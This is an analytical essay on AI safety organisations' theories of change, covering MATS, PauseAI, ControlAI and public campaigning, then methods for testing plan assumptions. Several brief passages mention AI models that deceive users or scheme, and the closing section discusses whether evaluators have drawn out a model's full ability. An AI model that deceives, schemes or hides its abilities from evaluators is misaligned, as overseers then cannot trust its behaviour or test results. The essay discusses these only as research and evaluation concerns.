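MATS is a fellowship that pairs people who want to work on AI safety with experienced researchers. Funders pay for housing, offices and living costs, and mentors give their time. MATS expects fellows to become better researchers by carrying out a supervised project, and then to join safety organisations, found new ones or work independently. It expects their research to make a catastrophe less likely. Research groups expect the same of their own research, so MATS relies on all of their assumptions and several more.

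The programme has grown from 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24 to about 120 in each cohort now, placed with about 100 mentors. Around 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, about eighteen for every place. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest, and mentors ranked those who reached the last stage.

MATS assumes that mentoring is a good use of its mentors' time. In the winter of 2023–24, 74 per cent of the mentors who answered a survey said mentoring took time from their existing research. The programme has a net benefit only if what fellows later achieve is worth more than the work their mentors set aside.

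MATS judged that cohort largely by predictions. Mentors thought that 77 per cent of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a paper for a top conference as first author, and that 41 per cent could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company. The mentors had chosen these fellows, so they had reason to think well of them. MATS also asked the fellows a more useful question, which was what they would have been doing without the programme. About 24 per cent would have done safety research alone, another 13 per cent would have done it with a mentor, and 21 per cent would have worked on something other than safety at a technology company. More than a third of the fellows were therefore heading for safety research anyway, so MATS may have made them better at it but did not bring them into the field.

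MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, from every period of the programme's history. It reports outcomes for 106 of them, all from the fourth cohort onwards, and gives no response rate. Across those cohorts combined, about 64 per cent of respondents had published something since the fellowship, 33 per cent had a paper at a top conference and 46 per cent had received funding. All ten respondents from the two rounds of the fifth cohort had published, compared with a third of the eighteen from the most recent round, who had had much less time.

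The employment figures are less reliable. Depending on the cohort, 83 to 100 per cent of respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation, and 50 to 100 per cent at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). Someone on a company's safety team could count as both, but that is unlikely to be true of most alumni. MATS's own commentary gives a lower range for safety organisations, of 50 to 80 per cent or more. The safest conclusion is that most respondents say they work in or near the field. Some frontier lab jobs may involve making models more capable, which is a possible harm of the programme.

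When MATS asked alumni how the fellowship had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter most, although skill was the most common single answer. A fellow who learns to do better research adds something to the field, but one who gets a job because of a reference may have displaced another applicant who would have done it nearly as well, in which case the field gains only the difference in how well they would do the job.

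Although the MATS survey relies on self-reports from alumni who chose to respond, it indicates that at least 68 have published since the fellowship and that not all graduates left the field. Alumni with good news are more likely to respond, so the survey gives a minimum for the number who succeeded and something close to a maximum for the proportion. MATS acknowledges this and treats the results as evidence about the upper bound of its impact. However, MATS also counted blank answers as "no", which pushes the reported proportion down.

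Even a 100% response rate would not show what the fellowship caused, because a programme that accepts one applicant in eighteen picks people who would probably have done well without it. MATS could make a better comparison, because its mentors rank applicants and put some on a waiting list. It could ask applicants who narrowly missed a place what they are doing two years later. Some will have joined another fellowship, so the comparison would show how much MATS adds beyond their next best option, which is close to what a funder wants to know.

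The next link, from training to a job, looks weak. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Organisations therefore hire very selectively and turn away promising people. AI tools make the problem worse, because newcomers now have to offer more than the tools can. If this is right, training more juniors mainly adds to the number of people waiting for jobs in the short run. MATS alumni may become supervisors in a few years, but for now the fellowship competes with employers for the same few supervisors' time.

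The London Initiative for Safe AI provides a shared workplace in London for safety researchers, small organisations and training programmes, and expects that people who work close together will do better research. When it published its theory of change, a reader publicly raised three concerns. The theory showed a possible route to impact but didn't state who would do what, or by when. Its last stages depended on a single channel, so a blockage there would stop everything. It also had many stages, each of which could cause a delay, while AI was advancing fast. The reader suggested a critical path plan, like those NASA used for the Apollo programme, to show which tasks have to finish before others can start and therefore which delays matter most.

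The missing dates are the most serious of these faults. A theory of change can hold at every link and still fail if the research arrives after the systems it was meant to make safe. A critical path plan for LISA would contain a lot of guesses, because nobody knows how long it takes to find a reliable test for deception, whereas NASA's engineers could estimate how long it would take to build a rocket stage. Writing the guesses down would still be useful. If an organisation expects dangerous systems in four years and its first results in six, it could miss that problem on a chart without dates. LISA has less control over the final channel, which depends on what its researchers and the developers do, but it can at least choose tenants who rely on different channels.

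### Influence from inside institutions

For most of its history, the AI safety field tried to change policy by putting knowledgeable people close to decisions. Transformer's November 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game". Some safety researchers take jobs at AI companies and argue for more resources, while others join governments or advise them from think tanks. The theory assumes that officials and executives will do more about the danger once someone they trust explains it, and that they have the power to act.

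Insiders can point to several results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set transparency requirements for AI developers, the UK government set up an institute to test advanced models and recruited staff from leading companies, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had wanted. Inside companies, researchers won a share of computing power for safety work. But President Trump later rescinded the executive order, and the EU has delayed and cut back important parts of its Act.

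These reversals expose a rarely stated assumption of the inside game, that the people who made a decision, or others like them, will remain in charge. An official can adopt a good rule without any public demand for it, but then few voters will notice when a successor drops it. Amba Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group concerned with the power of technology companies. In the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she says the group had concentrated on government policy and has concluded that this will fail unless people build power from below. Industry has also become better organised. Leading the Future, a network of American political funds that supports candidates friendly to AI, started in August 2025 with more than 100 million dollars.

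### PauseAI's plan for a global halt

PauseAI is the largest international protest group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Its *Theory of Change* starts from the outcome the group wants, a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group thinks the main obstacle is the race between companies and between countries, which puts any that stops alone at a disadvantage. It also thinks that people underestimate how fast AI is improving and find the worst outcomes hard to take in.

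PauseAI sees two routes to a halt. In the first, a few countries start negotiations and others join, as happened with the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The second goes through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train advanced models, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. The group argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop, so it wants to lobby these companies and the governments with influence over them. Volunteers support both routes by recruiting members, protesting, informing the public and writing to politicians.

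Neither route is as easy as the examples suggest. CFC manufacturers had substitutes to sell, and blinding lasers had never been a large business, but PauseAI itself stresses how much money and power countries hope to gain from AI. A stop at ASML would cut off future chips but leave existing ones running, so training would slow before it stopped. The governments that could force such a stop are among those most eager to win the AI race.

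PauseAI says that a lack of expert concern or public support is not the problem. Its claim that 86 per cent of AI researchers believe the control problem is real and important may well be right, but this is weak evidence that they support a pause. A researcher can think a problem important and want more research on it without wanting everyone to stop work. PauseAI gives no number for its claim that most people want AI slowed down, but independent polls are consistent with it. A Gallup poll from October 2025 found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower progress, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72 per cent of British respondents would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws on it. These answers show broad support for rules, but a global halt is a much larger demand, and people who agree with it in a survey may not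 consider it when they vote.

PauseAI also gives two different explanations in its published theory for why politicians do not act. It identifies the core problem as a lack of information and emotional understanding in politics, but concedes elsewhere that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow down because of the economic and strategic benefits. A briefing should be enough if politicians lack only information, but they also need to hear from voters if they lack a reason to give up those benefits.

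PauseAI now describes its main job as building a body of voters that politicians can see and count, and it leaves most briefing and drafting to other organisations. At a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI has operated on less than 600,000 dollars since 2023 and has national groups in more than fifteen countries. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, so its visible support is still small.

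### ControlAI and the lawmakers who had not heard

ControlAI, a non-profit with fewer than fifteen staff at the time of its latest results, wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its Direct Institutional Plan is to meet every relevant person in the democratic process, explain the risk of extinction and the proposed remedy, and ask for a specific action, repeatedly if necessary. ControlAI (2026) expects informed governments, backed by public demand, to pass national bans and then form a coalition of countries that would enforce the ban internationally with inspections and sanctions, as countries do with nuclear weapons.

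Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, explained its reasoning in early 2026 in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. He divides political work into four steps: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and giving them something to do. In his experience, most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or the argument that it could cause extinction. He says other AI policy groups act as if persuasion were the obstacle. They talk to politicians about milder topics because they worry about respectability and the "Overton window", the range of ideas people consider politically acceptable. ControlAI skips persuasion, which Alfour thinks is the easiest step because people already care about staying alive. He would consider political compromises only once every politician has been informed.

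ControlAI began with unsolicited approaches to British lawmakers, and its results there are the best test of his view so far.

| Step | Result in the UK by early 2026 | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers accept a briefing | More than 150 | How many declined or never replied |
| Lawmakers support the campaign statement | 112, of whom a critic counted 35 as members of the House of Commons | Whether they would do anything costly |
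| Parliament discusses the subject | Two debates in the House of Lords and one amendment to a cybersecurity bill | Whether ministers change their position |
| Parliament passes a law | None | Whether the earlier steps lead to one |

By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 offices in the US Congress. In Canada and Germany, where it had one staff member each, the number of lawmakers it had briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. It also says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. About 30,000 people had used its online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and America.

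ControlAI reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. These lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so they are probably more open to the subject than those who did not. Even so, the British results show that some experts were wrong to warn Alfour that extinction could not be raised with politicians at all.

Critics in the comments on Alfour's post accepted that but disputed what else followed. One pointed out that 35 members is a small share of the 650 in the House of Commons. He looked up five of the signatories and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the others he found nothing, or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. He also noted that 33 members had signed a motion in February 2026 about the harm chatbots might do to children and vulnerable adults, which suggests that a statement critical of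 AI can collect about that many names without much effort. He was also unimpressed by the debates in the House of Lords, because it has little power and debates several topics every working day.

Alfour replied that he had been arguing against avoiding the subject, and that the post was not a full report on ControlAI's effectiveness. This is a fair defence of the narrow claim, but he had also written that ControlAI had reliable methods that could scale with more money, and had criticised people who chose to work at evaluators and on technical research. To support that comparison, he would need evidence that his approach reduces risk more than theirs, and a list of signatures doesn't show this. The critic observed that Lake's speech drew heavily on Apollo Research's experiments, so in at least one case the briefing and the technical work depended on each other.

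Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions from "real" ones. He argued that attention and information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that lawmakers will pass a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money only if they accept the worldview behind it. The wording of ControlAI's statement supports this. Lawmakers who sign it agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, but they ask the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, which they can do without agreeing to a ban.

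Alfour and his critics disagree partly because they mean different things by "persuasion". Alfour means getting people to care whether they live or die, which is easy. His critics mean convincing people that the danger is real enough to justify giving up large benefits, and ControlAI has not yet had to show that it can do this. ControlAI has mostly met lawmakers who were hearing about superintelligence for the first time, and the proportion who agree may fall once industry lobbyists have briefed them too. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, which draws on research into public opinion, reports that attempts to change beliefs work very poorly on people who already know a lot about a subject.

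Alfour accepts that the campaign has to move beyond statements, and says he wants a series of public political actions, each more difficult and important than the last. ControlAI called the UK its "proof of concept" and said that 2026 would be the year to turn attention there into policy, so outsiders have a date by which to judge it. Votes on the amendment, or lawmakers spending their own time on the subject unprompted, would be better evidence of progress than another hundred signatures.

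He also makes the moral argument that it is dishonest for someone who believes in a risk of extinction to work on AI policy without saying so plainly. On that view, candour would be right even if it were less effective, and the British results matter mainly because they remove the excuse that it does not work.

### What moves the public to act

Groups that want pressure from voters must also show how worry will lead to action, because people who worry about something usually don't act on it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, calls this the "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund appeal for research money. Polls find that most people are worried about AI and want it regulated, yet few join campaigns or contact politicians. The Lab's report *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes the AI safety movement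 as small and concentrated in richer countries, with one camp working on present harms and the other on the risk of extinction.

In March 2026 the Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, describes the results. Damage to the environment scored highest, at 100, while job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of people who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms that were happening now and to harms that affected others they felt responsible for.

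*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of messages on 1,063 respondents, also found that extinction did poorly, ranking last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away thoughts of their own death, find exponential change hard to imagine, and can't see a part for themselves in a story in which everyone dies. Jobs were among the strongest topics in their study but only middling in the Lab's trial. Campaigns therefore have better evidence for avoiding extinction messages than for leading with any particular topic.

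These results seem to contradict ControlAI's, which came from talking about extinction "without mincing words". Both can be right because the audiences and requests differ. Lawmakers get a private meeting with someone who can answer questions, and national security is part of their job, whereas members of the public read a few paragraphs and have no obvious way to help. The evidence supports talking about extinction with lawmakers and starting with something else when addressing the public.

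PauseAI has already begun to do this. In 2026 its national groups ran a joint campaign on job losses to start a conversation about catastrophe. The approach assumes that people who join because of job losses will stay because of catastrophic risk, which neither experiment tested. Other experiments, by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 British and American participants, are mildly encouraging. Reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, so the two do not seem to compete for attention, though this does not show that one leads to the other.

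Local fights over data centres, the buildings that house AI hardware, show that harms close to home can mobilise people, but that this opposition is hard to use to make AI safer. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts PauseAI's 300 marchers with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a project. The comparison overstates the difference in support, since signing a petition takes much less time than marching. But communities across America have blocked or delayed data centres worth many billions of dollars, which no campaign about extinction has matched. Most of these residents object to noise, water use and electricity bills, so a developer can satisfy them by building somewhere else without making the models any safer.

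The essay argues that narrow campaigns sometimes produce broad laws. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator wide and expandable powers over internet platforms. Rules won for children or workers might likewise require testing, incident reports and independent oversight that would also help with catastrophic risks. The essay acknowledges that this is the least proven of its claims. Checking whether a chatbot is suitable for children gives a regulator experience of AI companies, but doesn't teach it how to tell whether a model is scheming.

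### Lessons from other movements

People usually compare AI campaigning with climate campaigning. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab argued that the climate movement had turned scattered concerns into a global demand, while protests about AI remained local and separate. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at the Lab, told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from having groups that work in different ways. Some try to change public opinion, while others elect candidates or buy shares in energy companies to influence them. They can disagree about methods because they share the goal of limiting warming. Film writers worried about their pay, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about extinction share no such goal, although Rogers thought they might find one if they met regularly.

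AI safety campaigners also have no equivalent of the yearly emissions and temperature figures that climate campaigners can use to judge their progress. Climate politics in the United States divided along party lines, and Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, said that AI campaigners had to avoid this "at all costs".

Evidence on whether protest works is mixed. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* found no loss of public support for climate policies in three national surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken around the time of protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a later randomised trial in which some people read an article about such activism. Readers became more likely to name the environment as one of the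 country's main problems and slightly more likely to support environmental policies. They also became slightly less likely to call themselves environmentalists, and the article had no measurable effect on what they intended to do.

Animal campaigners got a similar result when Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, in 2023. Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the protest drew much more public attention to the issue but had mixed effects overall. Disruption seems to make people think about a subject more reliably than it wins them over. Majorities already favour regulating AI, so AI safety campaigners may need greater attention most, provided their protests don't cause a backlash that loses them existing support.

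Protests against genetically modified crops are the most hopeful precedent for PauseAI. *Go Mobilize*, a study of lessons for an AI pause, credits them with a de facto European moratorium in the late 1990s. The protesters faced powerful companies and had no clear disaster to point to. The moratorium did not stop American farmers from planting the crops, but European consumers could still avoid them, so a regional halt gave the protesters much of what they wanted. A regional halt to AI development would not protect anyone from a system built elsewhere, so PauseAI insists on an international one.

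### Whether to build a mass movement

By 2025 some people in AI safety had concluded that trying to influence policymakers directly was failing and that the field needed voters' support. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued against them that September in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht makes two arguments about whether seeking voters' support could work as a theory of change.

One difficulty for campaign groups is that useful policy demands keep changing, and movements are bad at changing theirs. A campaign that had united around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would have ended up asking for something unworkable. Members who joined for one demand tend to see a new one as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether road deaths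 were falling. AI safety has no comparable measure, so a movement is likely to keep its old demands or drift towards whatever its members feel most strongly about.

The other argument is that organised support counts for less than spontaneous support. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they were swayed because the opposition looked genuine, with figures such as Steve Bannon leading it. If safety funders had paid to create that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as artificial, and might in future dismiss real public feeling too. He also expects opponents to blame respectable safety organisations for the behaviour of protesters. That risk became more concrete in April 2026, when police arrested a man for an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. The man had posted in the online forum of PauseAI, which condemned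 the attack.

PauseAI's answer to the first argument is only partly convincing. It says that a pause is a means to an end, that it would back a better means if somebody found one, and that a movement can't unite around a carefully qualified list of policies. But the need for a single clear demand makes that demand hard to change later. The group argues more convincingly that voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety policy to pass. This holds as long as politicians can't satisfy those voters with a weak law that has "AI safety" only in its title, but Leicht thinks they often could.

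Several people who favour a movement think the field's own habits are a bigger obstacle than the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, describes a March protest against the AI race that drew at most a couple of hundred people in San Francisco, a city with a long tradition of protest. It cites an earlier survey of seventeen AI safety experts, whose main complaints about their field included theoretical argument and insularity. The article argues that concerns about jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks could bring in people who would never attend a march about superintelligence, if safety advocates gave up some control over the message. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that such an alliance would fill up with people who misunderstand the problem, citing the argument over data centres' water use. Rogers replies that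 experts underestimate how well the public can follow complicated subjects.

The moratorium vote gives some support to both sides. Public feeling affected the result without a mass movement for AI safety, which counts against relying on insiders alone but also suggests that such a movement wasn't needed. However, the vote blocked an existing proposal. Winning a new treaty would take longer and would need public pressure throughout years of negotiation, and spontaneous anger rarely lasts that long.

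Leicht's alternative is a collection of narrow groups, each representing people with a specific interest. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by supporting laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Other groups could represent workers or artists. Narrow groups would be harder for outsiders to take over, and one that misbehaved would do less damage to everyone else. But they would also have less reason to stay involved. A group that wants protection for artists may stop campaigning once artists have it, well before anyone has dealt with the risks that led safety funders to support the group.

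## How assumptions are found, ranked and tested

A research group, fellowship or campaign depends on more assumptions than its staff can check. To find where its plan is weakest, an organisation has to write its assumptions down, work out which ones matter and watch for signs that they are wrong. Assumptions come in several kinds, and people often look for only one.

The most familiar kind of assumption concerns a causal link. An evaluator may assume that a developer who receives proof that its model deceives users will retrain the model. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that tests anti-poverty programmes, advises charities to write down specifically what could prevent each step in their diagram from leading to the next. "Work schedules prevent 40% of participants from attending morning sessions" is more useful than "low attendance", because staff then know what to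 measure and can consider moving the sessions. Similarly, an evaluator could replace "the developer ignores us" with "our report arrives a week before launch, too late for retraining".

Other assumptions concern conditions that an organisation's whole plan depends on but that it does not try to change. For example, Apollo Research's theory of auditing assumes that only a few organisations can build the most powerful systems. If hundreds could, most dangerous models might go untested even if Apollo worked perfectly with each of its customers.

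The hardest assumptions to notice are about the model's structure: which events it includes, what order they can happen in and how they connect. An evaluator who draws a chain from training to testing to release to harm has assumed that no harm can happen before release. Checking each arrow in the chain will not expose this assumption, because the chain has no arrow that goes from training or testing directly to harm.

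### Assumption-Based Planning

The US Army faced a similar problem at the end of the Cold War, when the trends its long-range planners had relied on no longer helped them predict the future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) described a method they had developed for the Army at RAND, an American research institute. The method is mainly for checking existing plans. Planners start by identifying what their plan takes for granted, which they can do now without predicting the future.

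Organisations begin by listing their assumptions, including those that everyone treats as facts. Staff rarely write down the most dangerous ones. When the RAND team studied a proposed Army doctrine, it found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated, including that American long-range weapons would be effective. Staff can find such an assumption by noticing that much of a plan depends on something and that nobody has discussed what to do without it. Dewar and colleagues recommend looking at statements that reflect a choice. For example, an evaluator's decision to test models only before release implies something about the world, unlike a promise to do excellent work.

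The planners then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. The 1993 report used the word "important" instead of "load-bearing". Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, changed the term. An assumption can be important in the everyday sense without being load-bearing. For example, the Army assumed it would fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing for that, but its doctrine would have stayed the same if it had fought alone.

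To find events that could break an assumption, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army should now be doing. The questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter, without anyone having to predict them.

If the list is too long, planners can rank assumptions by importance multiplied by chance of failing, and drop the lowest-ranked. Innovations for Poverty Action similarly tells charities to start by testing the assumptions that are both important and uncertain. Dewar and colleagues were reluctant to drop any assumptions, because planners are poor judges of what is too unlikely to consider. For example, Army planners might once have dismissed the possibility that the threat to Western Europe would disappear.

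For each remaining assumption, the planners set signposts, which are observable events chosen in advance that show the assumption is failing. A good signpost is hard to misread or fake. The planners also choose shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails. Dewar explains the difference with a plan for a dinner date. If the car has been unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, and asking whether a neighbour could lend theirs is a hedging action. People find hedging actions harder to think of because they have to imagine that the assumption has already failed. Dewar and colleagues therefore suggest describing a world in which it has failed and planning for that world.

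No organisation has the resources to take every action at once. An action can wait if the signpost will appear early enough to leave time to act, or if the organisation could carry out the action quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise the organisation should consider starting it now.

### The method applied to an invented group

Suppose a group of twelve people tests new AI models for their ability to attack computer networks. Two developers give it access for three weeks before each release. If the group finds a dangerous ability, it expects the developer to add protections or delay the release, so that fewer criminals can use the model. Its plan covers two years.

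The group lists six assumptions: it can hire two more engineers, its computing budget is secure, both developers will keep giving it access, its tests reveal everything a model can do, developers act on bad results, and no harm happens before release. The last is not in the plan, and a new employee finds it by asking why all the testing happens in the final three weeks.

Failing to hire would slow the work without changing the plan, so the hiring assumption is not load-bearing. The computing budget is load-bearing, but a signed contract covers it for both years. The group needs signposts and actions for the other four assumptions.

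| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep giving access | A developer shortens the testing period or sends an older version | Agree written terms for access | Build tests that run on publicly available models |
| Tests bring out a model's full ability | Users get a released model to do something it failed to do in tests | Ask for more time and for a version without safety training | State in every report what the tests could have missed |
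| Developers act on bad results | A developer releases a model unchanged after a serious warning | Agree beforehand which results would mean a delay | Secure the right to publish findings |
| No harm happens before release | A developer's staff use a model for a month before the group sees it | Ask for access as soon as training ends | Learn to review how developers secure and monitor models in internal use |

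A developer could end the group's access with a week's notice, and tests for public models might take six months to build, so the group has to start building them immediately as a hedge. It also has to negotiate now for the right to publish, because a developer that has just ignored a warning is unlikely to grant it.

The group should also check whether an action that protects one assumption weakens another. If it keeps its access by toning down its reports, developers will have less reason to act on them. Dewar warns that plans often create new assumptions. A manufacturer that modernises its factory to compete with a cheaper rival may come to depend on stable interest rates.

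There is little evidence that Assumption-Based Planning improves results. Dewar reports that all the main branches of the US military have used it, as have companies, universities and a water district. He says it typically uncovers one or two unstated assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, but admits that it is difficult to count the surprises a method has prevented. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so. In 1993 Dewar and colleagues had proposed judging the method by whether planners found it useful, which is a weak test because planners may like a method that only makes them feel prepared.

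### Premortems

The premortem is a simpler technique that researchers have tested in experiments. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) tells a team to assume that its project has just failed and then think of plausible reasons. The invented evaluation group might imagine that it is two years later and criminals have used a model the group cleared to shut down a power grid. Klein wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak during planning. Predicting failure can seem disloyal, but this is less of a risk when everyone on the team has to explain why the project failed.

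Much of the evidence on premortems concerns people's confidence in a plan. *The premortem*, an online chapter on the technique, describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had already failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it doesn't make the plan better.

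*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) came closer to measuring results. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets completed six timed field exercises, using a premortem for half the exercises and the standard military review for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach, and took no longer. Peabody also compared the premortem with asking people for the worst case. The number of reasons for failure did not differ significantly between the two methods among 72 participants, but the premortem produced more reasons among another 82.

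*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem made participants less overconfident, especially compared with imagining success, but also more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Those who did a premortem did no more than other participants to improve their results.

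An AI safety group's premortem could produce a long list of outside causes, such as a change of government or faster AI progress than anyone expected, and very little about whether the group's own tests are any good. The group could guard against this by asking separately for causes within its control. It could also link each cause to an assumption that already has a signpost and an action, since a premortem alone does not seem to make people act. These participants were individuals with small personal stakes, so a team whose jobs depend on a project may behave differently.

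### The arithmetic of causal chains

An organisation that has estimated how likely each link is to hold can also estimate how likely the whole chain is to hold. If a plan depends on five independent links, each with a probability of 0.8, its chance of success is only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, even though each link looks fairly safe.

A plan with four links at 0.95 and one at 0.4 also has a total of about 0.33, but it needs a different response. Raising the weak link to 0.6 lifts the total to 0.49, while making a strong link certain lifts it only to 0.34. The separate estimates are therefore more useful than the total.

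A second route to the same goal helps less the more links it shares with the first. Suppose each route has five links and each link holds with a probability of 0.8, so that one route alone works with a probability of 0.33. If two routes are fully independent, the probability that at least one works is 0.55. If they share the first three links and separate only for the last two, the shared links all hold with a probability of 0.51, and at least one of the separate pairs holds with a probability of 0.87. The probability that at least one route works is then 0.51 × 0.87, or 0.45, so the second route adds 12 percentage points instead of 22. Shared links also limit the benefit of multiple routes in the London Initiative for Safe AI's plan, which has a single final channel, and in the overlapping theories of impact for interpretability.

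Some people object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes ambitious plans look less likely to succeed than they are, because the steps are correlated and organisations adapt. Invented figures can test both parts of the objection.

To see the effect of correlation, suppose developers are equally likely to be cooperative, which gives every link a probability of 0.95, or hostile, which gives every link 0.65. Each link still averages 0.8. The chain works with a probability of 0.77 if developers are cooperative and 0.12 if they are hostile, which averages 0.44. Simple multiplication gave 0.33, so the objection is correct here. But correlation also makes a second route less valuable. Adding a separate second chain raises the probability to 0.58, a gain of only 14 points, because hostile developers tend to block both.

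Correlation between links can also lower the overall probability of success. The more serious the danger an evaluator finds, the more money a developer may lose by acting on it, so finding a serious danger can make the developer less likely to act. Planners can account for this by estimating how likely each link is to hold, assuming the earlier ones have held. For example, they would estimate how likely the developer is to act once an evaluator has had access and found a danger. Multiplying these estimates is correct however the links are related.

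An organisation can adapt by repairing failed links. If it notices and repairs half of its failures, each link rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the total rises from 0.33 to 0.59. However, it can repair only the failures it can see. If it can repair half of the failures in the first three links but none in the last two, the total is 0.47. AI safety groups are closer to this position, because they can tell whether a developer has granted access but not whether a catastrophe has become less likely. Planners also forget links, and including them lowers the total. A sixth link at 0.8 would reduce the original 0.33 to 0.26.

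### Changing the structure of an estimate

Threat models use the same arithmetic, but in them a long chain makes catastrophe look unlikely. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps that would all have to go badly for catastrophe to occur. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, objected that this treats safety as the default. One could equally assume that catastrophe will happen unless a series of things go well. With five independent steps at 0.8 each, the risk is 0.33 if catastrophe requires all five and 0.67 if safety does.

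Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which events a model should contain and how they connect. An entry in an AI risk essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy argued that people in the field spend too much effort on the numbers in their models and too little on structural uncertainty. Its author, who had taught modelling in health economics, tested one assumption in Carlsmith's model. A chain of steps can model whether AI reaches catastrophe, but it leaves out whether something else happens first.

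The author modelled the chain as a race between a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, other disasters, and a complete solution to alignment. The probabilities and dates came from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. The author kept the probabilities fixed, drew the dates at random from the answers and ran the model thousands of times. The estimated risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

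The survey's middle estimates put catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only those dates, the solution always comes too late. But about a fifth of the answers put the solution first, and the random draws account for these.

The essay is good evidence that structure matters, but weaker evidence that 6.7 per cent is the right figure. Some of the reduction came from runs in which another disaster, such as a nuclear war, happened before AI could cause one, so that part is not a gain in safety. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, which would be true only if developers everywhere used it. The effect also depends on having time. In the model, the risk was roughly halved when advanced AI was invented in 2070 instead of 2024, so someone who thinks dangerous systems will arrive within a few years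 should expect a much smaller reduction from the change in structure.

### Making developers state their assumptions

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the same institute as Soares, listed the assumptions behind the tests that AI developers use to decide whether a model is safe. Evaluators usually give a model a proxy for a dangerous task and treat failure as a sign that the model lacks the dangerous ability. For an existing model, this reasoning assumes that the evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the proxy task also can't do the dangerous one, and that the evaluators have got the model to perform as well as it can.

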